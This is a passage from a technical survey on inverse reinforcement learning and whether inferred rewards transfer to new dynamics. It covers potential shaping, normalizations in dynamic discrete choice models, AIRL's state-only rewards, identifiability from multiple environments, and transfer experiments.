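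The consequences for the reward follow from two earlier equations. The softmax rule implies $\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and the Bellman equation defines $Q(s,a)$ as $r(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$. Together they give

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)+V(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

With enough records, an analyst knows $\pi$ and the transition law, but not $V$. Any function at all can stand in for $V$ in this equation, and the resulting reward reproduces the recorded behavior exactly. If the analyst uses $V-h$ instead of $V$, the reward changes from $r$ to

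$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a]-h(s).$$

Researchers call this change potential shaping, and $h$ the potential. At each step, it adds the discounted expected potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel on average, except for the first subtraction, $h(s_0)$. Since no choice affects the starting state $s_0$, all policies lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

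The potential can take any value in each state, so the data leave one number per state undetermined. The data usually cannot determine the discount factor either, and most analysts assume a value for it. In their survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain that without further restrictions a model can fit the choices equally well with any discount factor between 0 and 1.

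### The clone written as a reward

The table compares the true reward in the junction example, where $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.3$, with two shaped versions of it. The last two columns show how often a traveler goes Left in the original layout and after the exits are swapped.

| Reward | Going Left | Going Right | Arriving at G | Arriving at B | Left, original | Left, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
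| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Half for turning, half for arriving | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 95.3% | 50% |
| $\sigma\log\pi$ | −0.015 | −0.915 | 0 | 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The second reward describes a traveler who likes G but also likes turning left. In the original layout, Left always leads to G, so recorded trips cannot separate the two tastes, however many there are. After the swap, the two tastes favor opposite turns, and the traveler is indifferent between Left and Right. For any potential, if $d$ is its value at G minus its value at B, the value of Left minus the value of Right after the swap is $0.9(2d-1)$. Since $d$ can be any number, the records are compatible with any probability of going Left after the swap strictly between 0 and 1.

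Setting $V$ to zero everywhere in the formula for $r$ gives the third reward, $\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$. At the junction, this is $0.3\log 0.953\approx-0.015$ for Left and $0.3\log 0.047\approx-0.915$ for Right. At G and B only one action is available, so its probability is 1 and the reward is 0. Arriving at G is now worth nothing, and the traveler turns left only because the action itself has a higher reward.

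This reward makes the recorded policy the best one under every transition law. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one,

$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{\log\pi(a \mid s)\}=\sigma\log 1=0.$$

Every state is worth zero, so where an action leads doesn't affect the choice, and the softmax rule returns $\pi$. The reward is just the cloned policy rewritten as a reward. Rawat and Rust call it a "trivial estimator" that fits observed behavior perfectly. An IRL algorithm with a flexible reward function could return this reward, which would score perfectly on new choices from the source environment but transfer no better than behavioral cloning.

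### How a new transition law separates the rewards

Suppose the transition law changes from $p$ to $q$. The shaped reward can then be split into two parts:

$$r_h=\big(r+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[h(s')]-h(s)\big)+\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_p[h(s')]-\mathbb{E}_q[h(s')]\big).$$

The first part is the true reward with potential shaping under the new law, which is harmless. The second part acts as a false bonus or penalty on each action, equal to the discounted difference between the average potential the action used to lead to and the average potential it leads to now. For the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward, the potential is the true value of each state, which is 1 at G and 0 at B. After the swap, Left therefore gets a false bonus of 0.9 and Right a false penalty of 0.9, so Left appears better than Right by 0.9 when it is actually worse by 0.9.

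A small change in the dynamics can produce a small error. If Left led to G 80 percent of the time, the true reward would predict that 91.7 percent of travelers go Left, while the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward would still predict 95.3 percent.

A change in the discount factor causes the same kind of problem, because the loans in the shaped reward were calculated at the old rate. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, proved that the data do not determine how firms would respond to a change in the transition law or the discount factor, even when the analyst knows the old and new values exactly. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, covered a much wider range of decision problems and changes. They found that, unless the analyst assumes more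 about the form of the reward, the rewards that fit the data all predict the same response to a change in transitions or discounting only under restrictive conditions.

### Forecasts on which all the rewards agree

Economists call a counterfactual identified if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one answer. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, turns this definition into a practical check that the answer is the same for every set of parameters that is equivalent under the model. Several useful forecasts pass this check.

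The candidate rewards all give the same forecast when a payoff changes by a known amount. With the toll of 0.5 for going Left, the true reward predicts that 79 percent of travelers still go that way. Under the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward, Left is now worth $-0.515$ and Right $-0.915$. The difference is 0.4, as under the true reward, so the forecast is again 79 percent. The forecasts match because the toll adds the same amount to every candidate reward and the transition law has not changed, so the candidates still differ only by potential shaping.

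Removing an option is also safe if the remaining options lead to the same places as before, because behavior and the loss to the demonstrator are then the same under all the rewards. For instance, closing the road to G lowers the value of the junction to a traveler by 0.915 under both the true reward and the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward, where it falls from 0 to $-0.915$ under the latter.

An analyst can also compare policies in the original environment without knowing the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that using $\log\pi$ as the reward, with the noise scale set to one, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the original transition law and discount factor. At the junction, always going Left is worth 0.9 under the true reward and always going Right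 is worth 0. Under the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward, the values are $-0.015$ and $-0.915$, which also differ by 0.9. A clinic could use this result to check whether a proposed treatment rule would serve its doctors' own goals better than their current practice. But the result doesn't extend to new dynamics. After the exits are swapped, always going Right is better by 0.9 under the true reward, while always going Left is still better by 0.9 under the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward.

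Methods that recover a reward only up to potential shaping can handle counterfactuals such as tolls, closures and policy comparisons. Kang and colleagues write that counterfactual analysis is impossible with these methods, which is nearly right for counterfactuals that change the dynamics.

Forecasts are much less reliable when a payoff changes by a percentage than when it changes by a known amount. Suppose the attraction at G becomes half as good. Under the true reward, arriving there is now worth 0.5, and the share of travelers going Left falls to 82 percent. The $\sigma\log\pi$ reward assigns arrival at G a value of 0, and half of 0 is still 0, so the forecast stays at 95.3 percent. An analyst who knew that the value of G had fallen by 0.5 units could subtract 0.5 from either reward and get 82 percent. Gao compares this to describing a warming from 1°C to 11°C as a percentage. The increase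 is 1,000 percent in Celsius but only 3.6 percent in Kelvin, because the two scales have different zero points.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts that add a new option or give one group of people the preferences of another. The forecast for a new option is reliable only if the option's payoffs and transitions are suitable mixtures of those of existing options. They also show that data can determine how people will behave after a change without determining the change's effect on their welfare. If all the rewards at the junction double while the noise stays the same, the forecast is that 99.8 percent of travelers go Left under every candidate reward. But the traveler gains 0.886 under the true reward and loses 0.028 under the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward.

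Even for a known payoff change, predictions can become unreliable when several decision makers affect one another. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that a subsidy to one firm changes that firm's behavior, which is part of the environment its rivals face. For the rivals, the subsidy works like a change in the transition law.

All these results assume that the distribution of the shocks, including its scale, is known. Christensen and Connault (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that economic theory rarely specifies the distribution, and that forecasts can be sensitive to the choice because they often involve events too rare to appear in the data.

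### Normalizations that are really assumptions

Software for structural estimation nevertheless reports a single reward, because the analyst has ruled out the others. Analysts usually do this by fixing the payoff of one action in every state, often at zero. Many papers call this a normalization, as if it were a choice of units. It is harmless in a one-time choice, because only differences between payoffs matter. In a sequence of choices, an action also affects which state comes next, so fixing its payoff in every state amounts to choosing a potential.

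Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show how this works for firms that enter and leave a market. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in every period it is active, and it receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Data on entry, exit and operating profits determine only two combinations of these three amounts. One is the entry cost minus the scrap value. The other is the fixed cost plus the entry cost, minus the discounted scrap value. Researchers therefore commonly set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero.

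The next table applies both normalizations to an invented firm with a discount factor of 0.95. All three rows predict exactly the same entry and exit in the source environment.

| | Fixed cost | Entry cost | Scrap value | Value of a 25% entry subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True amounts | 5 | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 8 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 0 | 200 | 160 | 50 |

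Setting the scrap value to zero is potential shaping, with a potential of 60 for a firm that owns equipment and 0 for one that doesn't. It doesn't change the forecast for a subsidy of exactly 25, because the size of that payoff change is known. But if the government pays 25 percent of the entry cost, the subsidy is too small in the second row and too large in the third. In the third row, a firm could enter for 150 and sell its equipment a period later for 160, which is worth 152 today, so the model would predict that firms enter just to leave again.

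Kalouptsidi and colleagues found this pattern in a numerical model of entry and exit. With the fixed cost set to zero, a proportional entry subsidy appeared to make repeated entry and exit profitable, so the model overstated the subsidy's effect on turnover and welfare. With the scrap value set to zero, the model could even predict a change in the wrong direction. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also report numerical examples in which the normalization reverses the sign of an estimated effect.

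The same can happen with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues returned to an earlier model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops, in which some of the costs of switching between land uses had been set to zero for lack of better information. They added data on farmland resale prices, which indicate how much owners expect to earn from their land, and rejected those zeros. The original and corrected models still agreed on how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But their forecasts differed, sometimes in direction, for a rise in the cost of replanting, like that from a fertilizer tax.

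Zurcher's buses are another example. Rust assumed that the cost of replacing an engine does not depend on the old engine's mileage, which rules out every potential $h$ except a constant. Mileage restarts from zero after a replacement, so the shaped payoff from replacing varies with the old mileage $x$ only through $-h(x)$. If that payoff must be the same at every mileage, $h$ must be too. The assumption would be wrong if a worn engine had a lower trade-in value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that once the replacement cost may vary with mileage, the data no longer determine how Zurcher would respond to a percentage increase in that cost. The earlier forecast that doubling the monthly mileage would raise the best replacement mileage by 41 percent also depends on Rust's assumption.

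### Where the data help least

Forecasts about some changes in dynamics are more reliable than the general result suggests. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examine models that separate the conditions a decision maker influences, such as whether a firm owns equipment, from outside conditions, such as market demand. If the analyst knows how outside conditions enter the payoff, apart from some coefficients, and these conditions vary enough to estimate the coefficients, then the potential can depend only on the conditions the decision maker influences. A change in how demand evolves does not change the expected potential after each action, so all the rewards that still fit the data give the same forecast. Most published forecasts about changed transitions are of this kind, and they hold if the assumed form of the payoff is correct.

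The assumption does not generally help when the change alters the effects of the decision maker's own actions. Examples include the swapped exits and a robot whose motors start to respond differently to the same commands. New dynamics are the main reason to want a reward instead of a clone, but records from one environment provide the least support when the dynamics change.

Reward inference is hardly needed for the safe forecasts, those that are the same under every reward that fits the records. One such reward is $\sigma\log\pi$, which an analyst can calculate directly from a cloned policy. A more elaborate reward may make better use of a small sample, but its forecasts for new dynamics can be better than the clone's only because of data from outside the source environment or assumptions about the reward.

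## Assumptions and extra data that make a reward transfer

The junction example reduces the problem to one equation. Let $x$ be how much more the traveler likes turning left than turning right, whatever lies at the end of the road, and let $y$ be how much more they like being at G than at B. The recorded trips show that Left is worth 0.9 more than Right, and the arrival comes one step after the turn, so

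$$x+0.9y=0.9.$$

After the swap, Left is worth $x-0.9y$ more than Right, so a forecast needs a second equation, either from an assumption about the reward or from records of another environment. An assumption requires no new data but may be false, while records of another environment may be hard or impossible to get.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the traveler cares where they are but not how they got there. Then $x=0$, and the log odds give $r(G)-r(B)=0.9/0.9=1$. With this reward, the forecast share of travelers who go Left after the swap is 4.7 percent, the same as under the true reward.

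Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved a general version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the true reward depends only on the state, and an analyst finds a state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy, then the two rewards differ only by a constant. They therefore lead to the same best policy under every transition law. Conversely, the paper proves that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under every transition law must be state-only too.

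The first theorem needs a condition on the dynamics. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in a single step. Every pair of states must be connected by a link or a chain of links. The condition matters because potential shaping adds the expected potential of the next state to the reward. If the reward cannot vary with the action, every action in a state must lead to the same expected potential. Under deterministic transitions, all the possible next states from a given state must then have equal potentials. The chains extend this equality to every state, so the potential is constant and harmless.

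Fu and colleagues do not limit this theorem to deterministic dynamics, but the argument has a gap when transitions are random, because only the averages have to match. For example, if every action leads to the same probability distribution over next states, the states may all be linked, but we can't learn anything about a state-only reward from the demonstrator's choices, because no action changes the odds of reaching any state.

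The junction example does not meet the condition. G and B are linked because the junction can lead to either, but neither is linked to the end of the trip. A reward of 0 at G and −1 at B therefore fits the records as well as the true reward of 1 at G and 0 at B. Both rewards give the same forecast for the swap, but their forecasts differ if the city opens a third exit that simply ends the trip. Under the true reward, 91 percent of travelers still head for G, compared with 49 percent under the other reward.

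### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues built the state-only idea into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a policy alongside a classifier, the discriminator, which tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. With a noise scale of one, the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator has the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s')+\pi(a \mid s)},$$

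where $f$ is a learned function and $\pi$ is the current policy. The policy then trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi$, or $f$ plus an entropy bonus. The two steps alternate until the policy behaves like the demonstrator. At that point the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss, so $D=1/2$ and $f=\log\pi$.

If $f$ may depend freely on the state and action, AIRL thus ends up with the cloned policy written as a reward, which is useless for transfer. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

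$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s).$$

The function $g$ is the candidate reward, and $h$ is a potential. Under deterministic dynamics, the demonstrator's $\log\pi$ equals $r(s)+\beta V(s')-V(s)$. The links between states make it possible to match the two expressions term by term, which gives $g=r$ and $h=V$, each up to a constant. After training, an engineer discards $h$, which accounts for the value of what comes next, and optimizes $g$ in the target environment.

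Fu and colleagues checked this on small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state paid a reward. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. When they let $g$ depend on the action as well, the resulting policy was only marginally better than random. (The state-only version also did best when they changed a simulated robot's body.)

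Many demonstrators care about their actions, which violates the state-only assumption. Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy it. The bus problem clearly doesn't, since the cost of a new engine belongs to the decision to replace the old one. If the traveler at the junction has $x=0.45$ and $y=0.5$, the state-only analyst predicts that 95.3 percent will turn right after the swap, but only half will. The analyst can't detect this mistake from one junction. In larger problems with several actions per state, there are more choice probabilities than state rewards, so the analyst may find that no state-only reward fits. The restriction can hurt performance even when the environment stays the same, as in one simulated running task where it cut AIRL's score by about half.

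### Fixing the reward of one action

Another option is the economists' usual normalization, which fixes the reward of one action in each state, known as the anchor action. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough to determine all the other rewards, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) goes through the proof. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, the softmax rule and the Bellman equation give

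$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s \mid s)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a_s].$$

With enough data, the analyst knows every term in this equation except $V$. Because $\beta$ is less than one, exactly one $V$ solves the equation. The analyst can then use $V$ to compute the reward of every other action. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in *Deep PQR* (2020), which uses anchor actions to estimate rewards with or without knowledge of the transition law.

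The option to quit often makes a plausible anchor. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform for serialized fiction. They used AIRL with a reward that depends on the action and neural networks that process the text of each chapter. The software package econirl implements their estimator, and its documentation includes a *Serialized-Content Example* in which a reader chooses each period whether to pay and read on, wait, or quit for good. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues set the payoff from quitting to zero, along with the potential once a reader has left.

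The equation for $V$ then simplifies to $V(s)=-\sigma\log\pi(\text{quit} \mid s)$. The fewer readers quit at a chapter, the more the rest of the story must be worth to them. With $\sigma=1$, a quitting rate of 20 percent implies a value of 1.6, and a rate of 5 percent implies 3.0. The reward for reading one chapter is this value minus the value readers expect from the story after that chapter.

With this model, Lee and colleagues found two groups of readers who together account for most reading and nearly all purchases. One group pays to read on, and the other waits for free access. In their simulations, the platform earns more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, because readers then get through the weaker episodes and buy later ones.

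A wrong value for quitting would not show up in the fit. Suppose 5 percent of readers quit at a chapter that ends on a cliffhanger, and stopping there annoys a reader by 1 unit. The rest of the story is then worth only 2.0, and the annoyance keeps some people reading. A model that sets the payoff from quitting to zero still reproduces the 5 percent perfectly, but it values the rest of the story at 3.0. If the platform adds a link straight to this chapter, the model overstates the link's appeal by almost a full unit. An error that is the same at every chapter matters less, because it cancels out when a change only moves readers from one chapter to another. Price forecasts are also safer, as long as the analyst knows how much readers dislike paying, because a price changes a payoff by a known amount.

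At the junction, a carelessly chosen anchor leads to the same forecast as a model that only copies behavior. Travelers have only one action at G and one at B, so the assumption requires the analyst to fix the rewards of both places in advance. If the analyst sets them to zero, as many do by habit, then $y=0$ and the equation gives $x=0.9$. This describes a traveler who likes turning left for its own sake, so the forecast after the swap is still 95.3 percent Left.

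*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, and Kang and colleagues note that the fitted policy is the same whatever value the analyst picks. For transfer, though, Rawat and Rust are right to call the assumption "far from innocuous", and the analyst has to base the value on real knowledge.

An anchor also requires enough data to estimate values precisely. If 2 readers out of 200 quit at some chapter, the estimated value of the story there is 4.6, and if only 1 quits, it is 5.3. One reader's decision changes the estimate by 0.7, and the error spreads to the estimated rewards of the other actions.

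### Watching the demonstrator in a second environment

Suppose the analyst also has records from days when the exits were swapped and travelers knew it. If 4.7 percent of them went Left, the second equation is $x-0.9y=-0.9$, and together with the first it gives $x=0$ and $y=1$. If half went Left, the right-hand side is 0, so $x=0.45$ and $y=0.5$. If 95.3 percent went Left, then $x=0.9$ and $y=0$. With both sets of records, the analyst can distinguish between rewards that fit the first layout equally well, without assuming which kind of reward people have.

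In a general problem, a wrong reward survives both sets of records only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping under both transition laws at once. That requires potentials $h_0$ and $h_1$ such that, for every state and action,

$$h_0(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[h_0(s') \mid s,a]=h_1(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[h_1(s') \mid s,a].$$

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that if only constant potentials satisfy this equation, the two sets of records determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrators may be different people if they have the same reward. A difference in discount factors can also replace the difference in dynamics.

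Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check:

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\beta P_0,\;\; E-\beta P_1\,\big]=2|S|-1.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $P_0$ and $P_1$ contain the transition probabilities, and the matrix $E$ copies each state's value to all of its actions. The combined matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each value of each potential. Its rank must be exactly $2|S| - 1$, because demonstrations cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. The junction fails this test because travelers make no choices at G or B, so their behavior doesn't show what either place is worth compared with ending the trip. The two layouts still determine $x$ and $y$, and the choice of turn depends only on these.

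Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to more than two demonstrators, to rewards built from known features and to estimated transition laws. They also give a weaker condition under which any reward that fits two environments produces the best policy in a particular third one. They show that the reward is not fully identifiable if the state includes conditions that the demonstrator cannot influence. For example, a taxi driver may hate rain, but driving does not affect the weather, so we cannot infer how much from the driver's routes. This matters only if the driver can avoid the rain in the target environment.

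Using data from two environments requires two assumptions that don't appear in the algebra: the demonstrator's reward is the same in both, and the demonstrator has adapted to each. Records from the first morning after an unannounced swap would show 95.3 percent of travelers going Left, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they strongly prefer turning left.

### Why two environments may not be different enough

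The rank condition either holds or fails, but even when it holds, a finite number of recordings can be too few to estimate the reward precisely. Suppose the second layout differs from the first only in that Left leads to B once in a hundred trips. The second equation becomes $x+0.891y=0.891$. Subtracting it from the first gives $0.009y=0.009$, so $y=1$, the correct value. But the analyst must estimate both right-hand sides from recorded choices, and dividing by 0.009 multiplies any error in their difference by about 111. With 10,000 trips in each layout, the standard error of $y$ is about 2.2, so the analyst cannot even be confident that travelers prefer G to B. With a full swap and the same number of trips, the standard error is about 0.01.

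*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this goes badly wrong. The example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount $b$. The rank condition holds for any $b$ above zero.

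A reward with the wrong sign, −1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, fits the first environment perfectly, because the actions there have no effect and the demonstrator chooses at random. It nearly fits the second environment too. If $b=0.01$, the demonstrator would take the slightly worse action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under the reversed one. It would take roughly 50,000 recorded choices in that state to tell these apart with any confidence. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect on the next state, a policy optimized for the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in discounted value, nearly the value of five steps in the good state.

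Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with angles that measure how different two transition laws are. For the junction, each layout's records define a line in the plane of $x$ and $y$, and sampling error widens that line into a band. The lines for the original and swapped layouts cross at 84 degrees, so their bands overlap only in a small patch around the true reward. The lines for the original and slightly changed layouts cross at 0.3 degrees, so their bands overlap along a long, thin strip that contains very different rewards.

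With more states, the rewards that fit each environment form a higher-dimensional flat space instead of a line, and two such spaces meet at several angles, called principal angles. Sorted by size, the first angle is always zero, because a constant fits everywhere. The second, $\theta_2$, shows how well the two environments can separate the rewards that are hardest to tell apart. It is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If both demonstrators come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible score under the learned reward, then in any new environment the policy trained on that reward loses at most

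$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound four times larger.

A reward learned in a single source environment also transfers approximately to another environment if even the *largest* principal angle between the two is small, meaning that the dynamics have hardly changed.

These bounds are far too loose for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With the softmax rule, $C$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and the length of the planning horizon. For rewards of up to 1, a noise scale of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. It is this large partly because a demonstrator who almost never takes bad actions reveals little about how bad those actions are.

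The angles themselves are more useful because an analyst can compute them from the transition laws before recording any demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the second angle and improved both the learned reward and its performance in two new settings, a south wind and a windless grid with rearranged controls.

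### Choosing which environments to record

Sometimes the analyst can choose the demonstrator's environment. A robotics lab can change the weight or friction of an object in minutes, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for picking the most informative environments from a fixed list. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with a known noise scale.

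They measure the information in an environment by how strongly the best policy there reacts to a small change in the reward's weights. If changing some combination of weights doesn't change behavior, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal that combination. At the junction, demonstrations in the original layout give information about $x+0.9y$ but none about $0.9x-y$. After a hundred days in that layout, one day with swapped exits adds far more information than another day with the original ones.

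The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then uses this estimate to work out how much information new demonstrations in each environment would add where the existing records are weakest. The demonstrator performs the task in the environment with the largest gain, the algorithm updates its estimate, and the process repeats.

After the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. After that, the loss depends on how many independent features of the reward can be learned from the listed environments together. If the analyst keeps cycling through the list instead, the guarantee gets worse as the list grows, because many of the demonstrations may be redundant. For an environment outside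 the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that can't be learned from any listed environment, and further demonstrations do not reduce that term.

Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated demonstrators on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 environments to choose from. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them gave no advantage and behavioral cloning was competitive. For more varied lists of environments, the next table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

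| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helps most when some environments on the list are near-duplicates and others are unusual. Having several environments matters more than choosing well among them, at least when the list is evenly varied. The last two rows are the most relevant to the choice between copying and inferring a reward. With records from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than a plain clone. This reward was not restricted, for example to depend only on the state, so it could contain an arbitrary potential. A third kind of method imitates demonstrators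 from several environments with a single robust policy. It scored 4.91 on the evenly varied list, close to the best rewards, but 24.47 on the other list.

Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 random mazes, where it needed 20 to reach the performance that cycling reached with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. A demonstrator who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are equally attractive.

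This fivefold saving came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. All the tests used small problems that a computer can solve exactly, with demonstrators that followed the assumed model. The method also requires a researcher who can change the environment, which rules out cases like Harold Zurcher's, since nobody could have asked him to run the Madison bus company under ten different sets of routes.

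### Estimating source and target together

After an assumption or a second environment has settled which reward to recover, the estimate still has sampling error. Analysts usually estimate the reward from the source records, then treat that estimate as exact when computing a policy for the target. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that estimating the reward and computing the policy together can reduce the damage from errors in the reward estimate. Their method needs demonstrations from the source, but from the target it needs only records of which state follows each action, no matter who acted.

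The coupled method targets the source's Bellman residual, the amount by which the two sides of the Bellman equation differ at the estimated values. In the two-stage procedure, this residual carries over into the reward and then into the target policy's values. The coupled method instead looks for source and target values that satisfy both sets of equations together, which corrects the target equation for any residual left in the source.

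A one-number example shows how the correction works. Let the true source value $q$ solve $u+\beta q-q=0$. An estimate that is too high by $d$ leaves a residual of $-(1-\beta)d$. Dividing the residual by $1-\beta$ gives $-d$, the amount to add to the estimate. In the full problem, the correction removes the part of the error proportional to the residual and leaves only smaller terms. Its accuracy is limited by how well the analyst knows the source dynamics, which play the role of $\beta$ here, so errors in the estimated transition laws of the source and the target remain.

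Coupling also does not reduce the ambiguity of the reward. With unlimited data, the two procedures give the same answer, which is wrong if the anchor is wrong.

Hao and colleagues compared the procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. They created the target environment by changing how patients respond, and used "no treatment" as the anchor action. The source data had 2,500 simulated patients and the target data had 25,000. At the lowest noise scale they tried, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values in the target from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret, the loss compared with the best policy, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the other noise scales, the error in the value estimates also fell several-fold, while regret fell by less than 5 percent.

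The two results are compatible because a policy depends only on how actions rank, and the two-stage estimates already ranked most actions well enough. Coupling would have added little here for an engineer who only needs a good treatment policy. It would matter much more to an economist who wants to know how much better off patients would be, which depends on the values themselves.

One variant of the coupled method estimated the target values about as well as the two-stage procedure, but its reward error was more than three times as large. Hao and colleagues traced this to poor estimates for the "no treatment" action, which enter the reward of every other action through the anchor. Their guarantees also require the source records to cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. If doctors in the source almost never give some combination of drugs, neither procedure has a sound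 basis for judging it in the target.

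## Experiments that move learned rewards and copied policies to changed environments

In robot simulations, rewards inferred in one environment have trained useful policies in another where a copied policy failed. But most published tests use the same maze and the same damaged robot, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing the best-known result. Studies of human decisions use more realistic data but rarely test what happens when the dynamics change.

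### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL, their method for separating a reward from its shaping term, on two tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The demonstrator had to pass a wall on the left, but in the target environment the only way past is on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant runs forward. For the target environment, they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait.

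They compared three ways of getting a policy for the target:

- They retrained a policy there on each learned reward.
- They moved a copied policy there without further training. It came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also trains a policy to fool a discriminator but keeps only the policy.
- They trained a policy there on the true reward, as a benchmark.

The table shows the average true reward over five runs. Higher is better, including among the negative scores.

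| What moved to the target | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward closed 98 percent of the gap between the copied policy and one trained on the true reward. On the ant, it closed about half. The best policy for the intact ant runs sideways, but the retrained ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that copying the old behavior could not have produced.

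AIRL's action-dependent reward did slightly worse than the copied policy in the maze. It encouraged the agent to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. One would expect this failure from a reward that only restates the copied policy.

GAN-GCL is an adversarial version of guided cost learning that scores whole runs instead of single steps. It failed in the changed environments even with a state-only reward, but it also did badly on most tasks when the environment stayed the same, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

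The comparison with GAIL is not entirely even, because a policy retrained on a learned reward trains with the disabled legs, while the GAIL policy gets no training in the target environment. The extra training can't fully explain the difference in performance, since a policy retrained on the action-dependent reward had just as much and still failed. But the experiment does not show how well a copied policy would do if it had some way to adapt.

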